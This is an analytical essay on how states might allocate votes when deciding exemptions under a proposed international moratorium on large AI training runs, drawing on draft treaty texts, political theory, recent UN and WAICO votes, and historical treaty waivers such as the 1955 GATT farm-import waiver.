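# Equal votes or votes weighted by computing power in decisions on AI training exemptions

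## What states would be voting on

A moratorium on AI training is an international agreement to halt or cap the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted treaty texts, and the newer drafts would let a state ask permission for a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. If states vote on these requests, the treaty has to specify whether a country with no advanced AI industry has as much voting weight as the United States or China, which would probably make most of the requests.

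### A request for one training run

In a hypothetical case, a company has a new training method that keeps small models obedient to their operators. Nobody knows whether the method works on large models, and the company can only find out by training one, which would take about three times the computation the moratorium allows. The company's home state, the applicant, asks the other member states for a training exemption, either for this run alone or for a class of similar experiments.

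The limit in such a treaty is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic step by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of these steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do. But nobody can confidently predict that before training, and computation is the available proxy. Anyone voting on the applicant's request would face the same difficulty, since the vote comes before the run.

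How long a training run takes depends on compute capacity, the total processing power of the AI chips available. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 1e24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), the limit in their draft. If the work divides evenly, 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in a little over a day and finish the invented experiment in three and a half days. The states likely to have both the chips and a reason to ask for an exemption are those with a frontier developer, a company or agency able to train AI systems at or near the highest current capability.

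A limit of 1e24 FLOP is low compared with what companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3e24 FLOP, the size of the invented experiment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 1e25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit as a buffer against algorithms that get more capability from the same computation. As a side effect, safety research on newly trained systems the size of those already in use would routinely need an exemption.

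The applicant would gain from the run even if its motives were pure. Its developer would have a model that rivals may not lawfully train, and the applicant could decide who gets to use it. The US government made such a decision on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an episode covered in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Lawfare reported in October that the models came back on 1 July. According to a 2026 memo from Uppsala University, states without frontier AI can either adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or hold back and risk falling behind permanently, both economically and militarily. An exemption for another state's developer makes both options a little worse, unless the applicant shares the results.

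Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the important risks of AI development as threats to all of humanity, including people in states that develop no AI. On that view, a country with no data centres could lose as much as the applicant from a bad decision on an exemption, but would gain less from a good one.

The case is less one-sided than this suggests, because a successful safety experiment would also help everyone. The moratorium is meant to allow time to work out how to build powerful systems safely, and a council that refused every large experiment might leave the world with no way of ending the ban. But useful experiments are hard to tell from the rest. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards whatever condition loosens the limit, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. If safety research were exempt, companies would presumably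 label a good deal of their training as safety research.

### The exemption clause in a draft treaty

Exempting particular kinds of training is a fairly new idea. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same limit of 1e24 FLOP, but the articles on the cap contain no exemption for individual runs. Instead, a future agency could lift the limit altogether once it had compelling evidence that it could build systems above the limit safely.

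A clause with an actual vote in it appears in the draft treaty published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The drafters of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* write that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. Their treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, a 15-seat Executive Council and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. Article IV sorts training runs by size:

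| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 1e22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Report to the agency in advance; the agency may monitor or pause the run, and 30 days without a reply count as approval |
| Above 1e24 FLOP | Ban, unless the Executive Council allows a carve-out by a two-thirds vote |

A stricter ceiling of 1e23 FLOP applies to post-training, which means further training of an existing model. This draft also counts any training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. A company that wanted to try its safety method on one of today's systems would therefore face a limit one-tenth as high as the limit for training a new model.

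The clause mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as activities that might qualify for an exemption. Because these are categories, a single vote could allow many training runs, all under the agency's oversight. The Director-General must also deem the activity safe, although the wording is ambiguous and this condition may apply only to activities outside the named examples. Council members without their own AI experts would have to rely mostly on the Director-General's opinion.

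Article IV does not specify who may request an exemption. It requires each state to ban oversized training runs in its own jurisdiction, so a company would presumably have to apply through its government. Applying would be of no use to non-members, because the treaty denies them the large chip clusters they would need.

Most states would not vote on exemptions directly. Every member has one vote in the conference, which elects ten of the fifteen council members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. Each council member has one vote, and Article III gives nobody a veto. An exemption needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could in principle grant one against the wishes of all five permanent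 members, who would need one ally to block it. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing signing that, and MIRI's draft of November 2025 gives the final decision to a council of only those two countries.

Raising the limit for every state could take fewer votes than exempting one state under this rule. The Director-General can propose a new threshold, and if a day of seeking consensus fails, a simple majority of the council members present and voting can adopt it. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough. An applicant with eight supporters would therefore have a strong reason to press for the general change instead. Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a "relaxation condition". A treaty would need to keep the decision to raise the limit separate from exemptions, or at least make it no easier than granting one.

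A refusal leaves the ban in place. Article IV provides no appeal, but it sets no waiting period before a second request. An applicant that accepts the refusal gives up the experiment and any findings from it.

Members agree in advance to treat unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If the Executive Council finds that a state has violated the ban, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. According to the commentary on *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the council could also take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as the equivalent body for chemical weapons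 can. Because the penalties are so severe, states that lost a vote on an exemption would care a great deal about how the treaty had allocated votes.

### Where things stand in late 2026

None of this is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. So far there is only discussion, on two separate tracks.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. These talks have produced no limit on training. China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization.

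The other track belongs mostly to countries that would vote on requests and seldom make them. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which voters on an exemption would need. Finally, it asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker power than licensing training runs, and the call proposes no moratorium or voting rule.

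According to the Finnish presidency's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original list includes Germany, Canada, Kenya and Moldova. It does not include any of the five states that would hold a permanent seat under the draft treaty, among them the United States and China.

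On 9 November, leading AI firms also pledged, alongside governments and researchers, to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The pledge again concerns testing and sets no cap on training.

### Equal standing and equal votes

If these two groups of states were to write a voting rule, the smaller states could appeal to a legal principle. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Sovereign equality means that all states have the same standing in law. Moldova, for example, has the same right to make treaties as the United States, and neither has legal authority over the other. People often take the principle to imply that each state should have one vote.

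The UN Charter recognizes the sovereign equality of all members in Article 2(1), but it does not give them equal voting power in every body. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly. In the Security Council, five members have permanent seats and can each block any substantive decision, and the other members accepted this when they joined the UN.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that early international organisations required unanimity because imposing a decision on an unwilling state would have violated its sovereignty. Its author describes it as a rough note drawn partly from conversations with language models. Under majority voting, an outvoted country loses this protection whether votes are equal or weighted, and its only consent is to the voting rule it accepted on joining. Practice after the Second World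 War was mixed. Forethought gives figures for 266 organisations, of which around 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. A treaty on AI training could therefore give its members unequal votes without denying their equality in law, provided that they had agreed to the arrangement.

The drafters could divide the votes in five basic ways. The simplest is one vote per state. Under weighted voting, members cast different numbers of votes according to some measure, such as money paid in or, for AI, compute capacity, most of which is in a few countries. A treaty can also reserve seats on a small council for particular states and give every council member an equal vote. It can give two groups equal power by requiring a majority in each, for instance among states with frontier developers and among states without them. Finally, a veto lets one member block a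 decision alone. Real treaties combine these methods, as does the If Anyone Builds It draft, which gives each state one vote in the conference and reserves seats on the council that decides on exemptions.

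## What a vote should reflect: statehood, exposure to harm, cost or capacity

To choose among these methods, the drafters would need a view of why a country should have a vote. It might deserve one because it is a sovereign state, because an accident could harm its people, because it has a lot to gain or lose, or because the agreement would fail without its cooperation. Each reason leads to a different voting rule. Most of the arguments come from international law and democratic theory and were not made about AI, so applying them to training exemptions requires inference.

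### Statehood and consent

Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace the argument from statehood to early modern writers on law, among them Hugo Grotius and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. Vattel argued in 1758 that people are equal by nature, and that nations are equal too because they live alongside one another much as people would without a government. He compared strong and weak nations to a giant and a dwarf, who are equally men, and concluded that a strong nation has no more rights than a weak one.

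This gives countries equal standing, but does not by itself give them equal votes. If we also assume that a state can be bound only by its own consent, the result is the unanimity rule of the early international organisations rather than majority voting with equal votes.

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen addressed this problem in a 1944 *Yale Law Journal* article, while the Allies were planning the United Nations. For Kelsen, legal equality means that states have the same capacity for rights and duties, though not all the same rights, and that the law treats them alike in like circumstances. A state that joins an organisation with majority voting has agreed in advance to accept decisions it votes against.

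Statehood therefore gives each country the right to refuse a voting rule, but does little to settle what the rule should be. The main advantage of equal votes may be the practical one that nobody has to measure anything, whereas every other rule depends on a figure for population, income or chips that governments could dispute.

A more familiar complaint is that states with equal votes have very unequal populations. *Oughton's Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* compares China, with 1.38 billion people, and Tuvalu, with 10,100, which each have one vote in the General Assembly. A two-thirds majority there could consist of 129 countries with 8% of the world's population, and 65 countries with less than 1% could block one. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) makes the same point about blocking, but recognises that equal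 voting gives small states a significant voice. These are extreme cases, since the smallest countries would all have to vote the same way.

If exemptions needed the votes of two-thirds of all states, small countries blocking an exemption would be less alarming than small countries granting one. A refusal by 65 tiny countries would leave the ban in place and prevent one experiment. But 129 countries with 8% of the world's population could grant an exemption and expose the other 92% to whatever risk the training run carried.

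Votes could instead be weighted by population, though not necessarily in proportion to it. An old argument in voting theory would give a country with a hundred times as many people only ten times as many votes. If people in a country make up their minds independently, the chance that one person's vote decides the country's position is inversely proportional to the square root of its population. Each country's weight should then rise with that square root to give everyone in the world the same influence. Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach this rule by a different route, for decisions with a range of options instead of a yes or no. They also find that the rule easily fails, because weights should soon be proportional to population if opinion divides along national lines.

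China would have about 137,000 votes for every one of Tuvalu's if votes were proportional to population, and about 370 if they were proportional to its square root. Plain proportionality seems the better fit, because people in the applicant's country would share the benefits of an exemption, so opinion would probably divide along national lines. But an American government seems unlikely to accept it, because China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, enough to block any two-thirds vote, and the United States has about 4%.

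### Exposure to harm

The argument from exposure to harm starts with people and turns to states only later. It rests mainly on the all-affected principle, which gives a person a say in a decision if and only if the decision affects that person's interests. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) bases the principle on personal autonomy: people should direct their own lives and, when a decision has to be made collectively, share in making it. If an AI catastrophe would reach every country, as Finke assumes, then people in countries with no frontier developer have a claim to a say in every exemption that carries such a risk.

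In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes. If the members grant an exemption, the training run could affect everyone, but if they refuse, it never happens and people far away may notice nothing. Nobody could then know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means nearly everybody on nearly every decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the idea, accepts this as the only coherent reading but concludes that the principle then loses its original purpose of drawing boundaries between democratic units. A worldwide electorate is absurd for a town's parking rules, but it is roughly what one would expect for a training run that might endanger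 the whole world.

The principle gives a say to people, but the members of a treaty are governments. A government without a frontier developer may care more about good relations with the applicant than about its own citizens' safety, and some governments do not answer to their citizens at all. At best, governments would vote as trustees for the people at risk. The principle also sets no weights for votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if participation rights rest on interests, it is by no means obvious that those rights should be equal.

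### Stakes and what they cost to measure

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On their view, equal votes suit a national election because stakes there are roughly equal. They regard equal power as a failure of respect when stakes are very unequal, because it leaves people with a lot to lose at the mercy of people who hardly care.

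They also prove a small theorem. Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) be how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a concave function, so that a given improvement counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Give each person a voting weight equal to the size of the difference that the choice between x and y makes to them:

w<sub>i</sub> = |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f(I<sub>i</sub>). This is because the weighted votes for x add up to the total gain from choosing x, and the weighted votes against it add up to the total loss, so x wins exactly when the total gain is larger. The vote is still necessary because the weights measure only the size of each person's stake, not which option serves that person better.

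Angell and Huseby illustrate the appeal of weighting votes by stakes with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal and pass if votes are weighted by stakes. If the three people were states that each wanted a training exemption, all three would get one. But the example works only because the opponents have little to lose. If each training run carries some risk of a worldwide accident, the opponents have a great deal to lose, and weighting votes by stakes may favour refusal.

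Compute capacity tracks one kind of stake, because a country with many chips would forgo more income under a halt on training than a country with none, although it could still use the chips to run existing models. Capacity does not track exposure to an accident, since people in a country without data centres could die in the same catastrophe as people in a country with hundreds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by how well people's lives go, not by money, and Angell and Huseby point out that a larger sum of money does not always mean a stronger interest.

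Compute is also a poor basis for weighting votes on single requests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options, and the options here are to grant or refuse one training run. If the United States made the request, a refusal would cost American companies money, but not Chinese companies. China would still have a large stake, since an American lead might threaten it, but the threat would not grow with the number of Chinese chips. If anything, the threat would be greater for a country with few chips, which would have less chance of catching up.

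Stakes would be very hard to measure, and the estimates might settle the dispute before anyone voted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by a theory of social justice, giving the worst-off as much priority as that theory requires. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should decide such questions together, whereas these weights build in one answer that nobody has voted on. Weights for AI decisions would also build in an estimate of the risk that nobody has voted on. A government that considers an accident nearly impossible would count mostly lost income, while one that fears extinction would find everyone's stake enormous.

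A scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoids some of this trouble. Everyone gets the same fixed amount of voting power and spreads it over the decisions that matter to them. Under a treaty, a small state could ignore routine requests and use its votes on the runs it considered most dangerous, but an applicant could also use all of its votes on its own request. Angell and Huseby reject the scheme as an ideal, because people whose lives depend on many decisions would have too little say in each, but they concede that it might need less data.

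States with frontier developers might claim extra votes because they understand the technology better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject this argument, because technical expertise does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, and experts can instead use it to persuade voters. They allow a possible exception where all voters share interests and differ only in what they know. A vote on whether a run might kill everyone comes close to that, except that the applicant also stands to gain from the run.

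### Capacity to make the agreement work

The argument from capacity is less about fairness than about keeping powerful countries in the moratorium. A moratorium restrains almost nothing if it does not bind the countries with frontier developers. Those countries will stay in it only if they can accept its decisions, and they will accept them more readily if they have a larger say. A description of Schwartzberg's *Transforming the United Nations system* makes a similar argument that one vote per nation does not match the distribution of power in the world, so nations are reluctant to give the UN the authority and resources it needs. It is plausible that powerful states would leave a moratorium, because they have left or bypassed other bodies they could not control.

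*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compares the AI race to a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only after losing faith in the others. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare a temporary lead. If Landemore and Tang are right about the incentives, then to stay in, Washington and Beijing mainly need assurance that the other is holding back. That would support giving each of them a way to block an exemption for its rival, but it is a much weaker argument for giving either enough votes to approve its own.

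Capacity explains why the leading states would have bargaining power, but does not show that they have a right to more votes. Paying a ransom may be sensible, but the kidnapper still has no right to the money. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat threats as an illegitimate source of influence and want institutions to remove or counteract them. Still, if the only moratorium on offer has unequal votes, and it would protect people in Moldova better than no moratorium, Moldova has a good moral reason to sign. But this justifies giving the leading states only as many extra votes as it takes to keep them in, and their share of the votes could then be far smaller than their share of the world's chips.

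### Mixing the measures

If no single measure will do, the drafters could average several. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg worked out a formula for the UN along these lines. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed weighted voting in which a country's share of the votes is

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is a state's percentage of the total population of the member states, C its percentage of contributions to the UN budget, and M its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every state. With 191 members, M was about 0.52%, and a third of that would have given even the smallest state at least 0.17% of the votes. According to Science for Peace's *Rational Scheme for a Reformed UN Security Council* (2004), budget contributions are almost proportional to national product, so C mostly reflects the size of a state's economy. A later variant in Global Governance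 Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* uses GDP and population as the main criteria.

The three terms correspond roughly to exposure, capacity and statehood, and the formula weights them equally without justification. On the figures of the time, the United States would have had 9.1% of the votes, China 7.7%, Japan 7.3% and India 6.0%. Together, the four would have fallen just short of the third needed to block a two-thirds vote. The United States and China, with under 17% between them, could not have stopped an exemption for somebody else. That may be an acceptable compromise for a UN with many kinds of business, but it gives the two states that matter most to a moratorium very little assurance. Replacing C with compute capacity would help them, but it would also bring back the doubts about what compute measures.

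### The same request under each rule

The example of the company with the untested safety method can be applied to a hypothetical treaty with only twenty members. The applicant country has 300 million people and 70% of the compute capacity. Its rival, which also has a frontier developer, has 1.4 billion people and 15%. Six partner countries, with 2 billion people and 12% of the compute, expect access to the finished model. The other twelve, with 600 million people and 3%, expect nothing. The applicant and its partners vote in favour, and everyone else votes against.

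For the stakes, suppose that the exemption is worth 10 points to each person in the applicant's country and 2 to each person in the partner countries. It costs each person in the rival country 3 points and each person elsewhere 1, through lost security and greater dependence. Leave out any priority for the worst-off. Then run the vote again with some chance of an accident, at an expected cost of one more point for every person in the world. No country changes sides, but the weights shift:

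| What the vote reflects | Measure | In favour | Result by simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statehood | One vote per state | 7 of 20 (35%) | Refused |
| Exposure, if equal for everyone | Population | 2.3 of 4.3 billion (53%) | Granted |
| Stakes, with no risk of an accident | Points gained or lost | 7.0 of 11.8 billion (59%) | Granted |
| Stakes, with a small risk | Points gained or lost | 4.7 of 11.5 billion (41%) | Refused |
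| Capacity, by weight | Compute capacity | 82% | Granted |
| Capacity, by consent | Agreement of both states with frontier developers | 1 of 2 | Refused |

The numbers are invented, and different ones would give different results. But the two rows on stakes differ only in how dangerous the run is assumed to be, which is the question the members have to answer. Giving priority to the poor could also change the outcome. If a point counted five times as much in the twelve other countries, the exemption would fail even with no risk of an accident.

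The two rows on capacity start from the same argument but lead to opposite results. If votes are weighted by compute, the applicant has 70% of them and can approve its own run over everyone else's objections. Requiring both states with frontier developers to agree lets the rival block the run. The second rule is closer to what the stag-hunt argument supports.

The outcome also depends on the threshold. With the two-thirds rule in the If Anyone Builds It draft, the request would fail under every method in the table except weighting by compute.

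### Asking people directly

All of these rules leave the vote with governments. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for some years that ordinary people should have a direct say. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) placed the idea in a tradition that includes New England town meetings and Brazilian participatory budgeting. The September 2026 essay with Tang applies it to the pace of AI development and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both national governments and frontier AI companies. Evaluators that the companies bring in, and that use the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

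A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described how a worldwide process might work. It would start with a consultation through the large AI platforms, several of which reach around a billion people a month, and could produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore suggests that the UN convene this global assembly.

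This fits the all-affected principle better than any vote among governments, but it has problems. Landemore admits that the users of AI platforms may not represent humanity, and that AI models tend to understate the world's moral diversity when they summarise what people want. The companies that run the first stage would also have an interest in the result. The final text would not bind states as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court can enforce it.

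An assembly of this kind would be too slow to rule on individual training runs. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests other work for such bodies, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do and reviewing afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Under a moratorium, citizens could decide what level of risk is acceptable and which purposes might justify an exemption. Governments would then judge whether a particular request met those conditions, and would still need a rule for counting their votes.

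## One vote per state, and how such bodies have handled requests for exceptions

In four prominent treaty cases from trade, environmental protection and arms control, every member had an equal say, yet the members still gave a leading power most of what it asked for. Smaller states had some success in attaching conditions, though these were often weak. The leading AI powers might fear a rule of one vote per state, since most countries have no frontier developer and could together refuse every request, but these cases suggest that the fear is exaggerated.

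### The rule in the World AI Cooperation Organization

One new AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), already uses equal votes. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, adds Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. China is probably the only signatory with a frontier developer.

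WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its functions include sharing technology, aligning technical standards and helping poorer countries build their own expertise. It is not a licensing body, but a moratorium could easily borrow its voting rule, in Article 7 of the agreement. Every member has a seat on the Council, and two-thirds of all members must attend a session. Members first seek consensus, which normally means that nobody formally objects to the text. If they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", they vote, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

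With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so at least 20 have to attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. The total has also changed since the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the number of signatories to at least 34. If they all ratify the agreement, the thresholds rise a little:

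| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends | Votes that block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 34 | 23 | 16 | 23 | 12 |

The smallest winning group is two-thirds of two-thirds of the members, or about 44%. A two-thirds rule can therefore let a minority of members decide if enough of the others are absent.

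The row for three members matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. If only two members attended a session, both would have to agree unless one abstained, because two-thirds of two votes is 1.3. Magliveras's worry that a single member could carry a decision in such a session therefore applies only if the other abstains.

Abstentions could matter just as much in a large organisation. The UN General Assembly does not count a country that abstains as "voting", and WAICO may well do the same. In the earlier hypothetical treaty with twenty members, the request failed by seven votes to thirteen. If the twelve countries that sided with the applicant's rival abstained instead, to avoid offending the applicant, the request would pass by seven votes to one. A moratorium with equal votes could avoid this by requiring approval from two-thirds of all members, so that an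 abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

The search for consensus gives small countries some influence before any vote, because the others have a reason to accommodate them. They don't have a veto, since the others can eventually outvote them. Seeking consensus also takes time, and a Forethought note cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations said they consider bodies with consensus rules worse at solving problems. WAICO protects minorities by requiring large majorities for important decisions instead of by weighting votes, as UN agencies have tended to do, according to the same note.

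Each WAICO member will have one vote, but members will pay different amounts. The Council will set contributions according to the classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten and an additional one for the least developed countries, so a rich member could pay many times as much as a poor one. China could also have a great deal of control over what the members vote on, even though its own vote counts no more than that of Laos. Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that China alone has devised and so far carried out, and the organization's headquarters will be in Shanghai.

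### An AI vote at the United Nations

WAICO has no voting record yet, but the General Assembly has voted on AI several times. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release lists 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian reports, including РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), list 42. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because the committee needs only a simple majority and abstentions don't count toward the total.

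The draft supports two UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. It also affirms the UN's role as a place to discuss non-military AI and calls for the transfer of technology to developing countries. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). Mexico also voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the General Assembly had already given the two bodies.

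The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay opposed the text. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said that some states did not want the text to express concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and countries, РАПСИ reports. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue.

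The vote did not divide countries with advanced AI from those without it. China voted with the majority, and many countries with no frontier developer were in the minority. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping to launch the call for control of frontier AI, so a government that wants more international oversight will not necessarily support every proposal for it.

The alignments also change from one vote to the next. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in a recorded vote requested by the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In November 2025, the United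 States and Russia were both in the minority when another committee approved two resolutions on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Leading powers do lose votes on AI in bodies where every state has one vote. But these votes were on recommendations, which had little effect on the losers, and the November draft still has to go to the full General Assembly in December. A government might vote more cautiously if its vote could stop a training run worth billions of dollars to an ally.

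The November draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Only 136 countries voted for or against it, so it would have needed 91 votes, and it received 79. If the same two camps formed over training exemptions, neither could get a request through under that rule, because each would have enough votes to block the other. On these figures, deadlock between two large groups is a more realistic worry than a revolt of small states.

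### Four requests for exceptions

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI do not excuse anyone from an obligation. For that, we have to look at older agreements. In the following cases, a leading power wanted to do something that the rules forbade, or to be late in doing something that they required:

| Request | Rule | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on farm imports, 1955 | Two-thirds of the votes cast, including more than half of all 34 members | Approval, with at least 18 votes | Almost 40 years |
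| US use of the pesticide methyl bromide after 2004 | Consensus in practice | Approval, for slightly less than the request | 12 years, with a new decision for each |
| Destruction of US and Russian chemical weapons after the 2012 deadline | Two-thirds of members present and voting | Approval by 101 to 1 | Russia finished in 2017, the US in 2023 |
| Nuclear exports to India, 2008 | Consensus of 45 members | Approval at the second meeting | No end date |

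### Farm imports and a waiver without an end date

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), banned most import quotas. It allowed them for farm products mainly where a government was also limiting its own farmers' output. American law conflicted with this rule. Section 22 of the Agricultural Adjustment Act required the president to restrict imports that interfered with federal farm price supports, and in 1951 Congress added that no trade agreement could override it.

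The other members had already tried to resist. When the United States restricted dairy imports in the early 1950s, the Netherlands complained, and in 1952 the members authorised the Dutch to limit imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tonnes for a year. The Dutch never used this permission, and the American restrictions continued. By the time the United States asked for a waiver, the other members knew it would follow its own law whether or not they granted one.

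Article XXV of the GATT let the members waive any obligation "in exceptional circumstances". Each member had one vote, and a waiver needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with those in favor coming from more than half of the members. There were 34 members, so the United States needed at least 18 votes for its waiver, and 12 votes against would have blocked it. The members granted the waiver on 5 March 1955.

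The decision excused the United States from its obligations under two articles, one on tariffs and one on quotas, as far as section 22 required. In return, the United States had to report every year on its restrictions and its reasons for keeping them. It also had to review a restriction if another member complained of serious harm, and to relax it if circumstances had changed. Members kept their right to bring complaints about lost trade, and they recorded their regret that the restrictions were necessary. They did not get an end date because the American negotiators would not accept one.

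This omission mattered most. In 1990, a GATT panel heard a complaint from the European Community about American restrictions on sugar and found that the waiver still covered them. The waiver ended only in 1995, when the new WTO agreements required members to replace farm quotas with tariffs. For almost four decades, the other members had learned from annual reports what the United States was doing, but had no practical way to stop it.

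The WTO has stricter rules. According to Forethought, a waiver needs a three-quarters majority, and under the WTO's founding agreement it must also state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, its conditions and its end date. Each year, members review any waiver that lasts more than a year, and can extend, change or end it.

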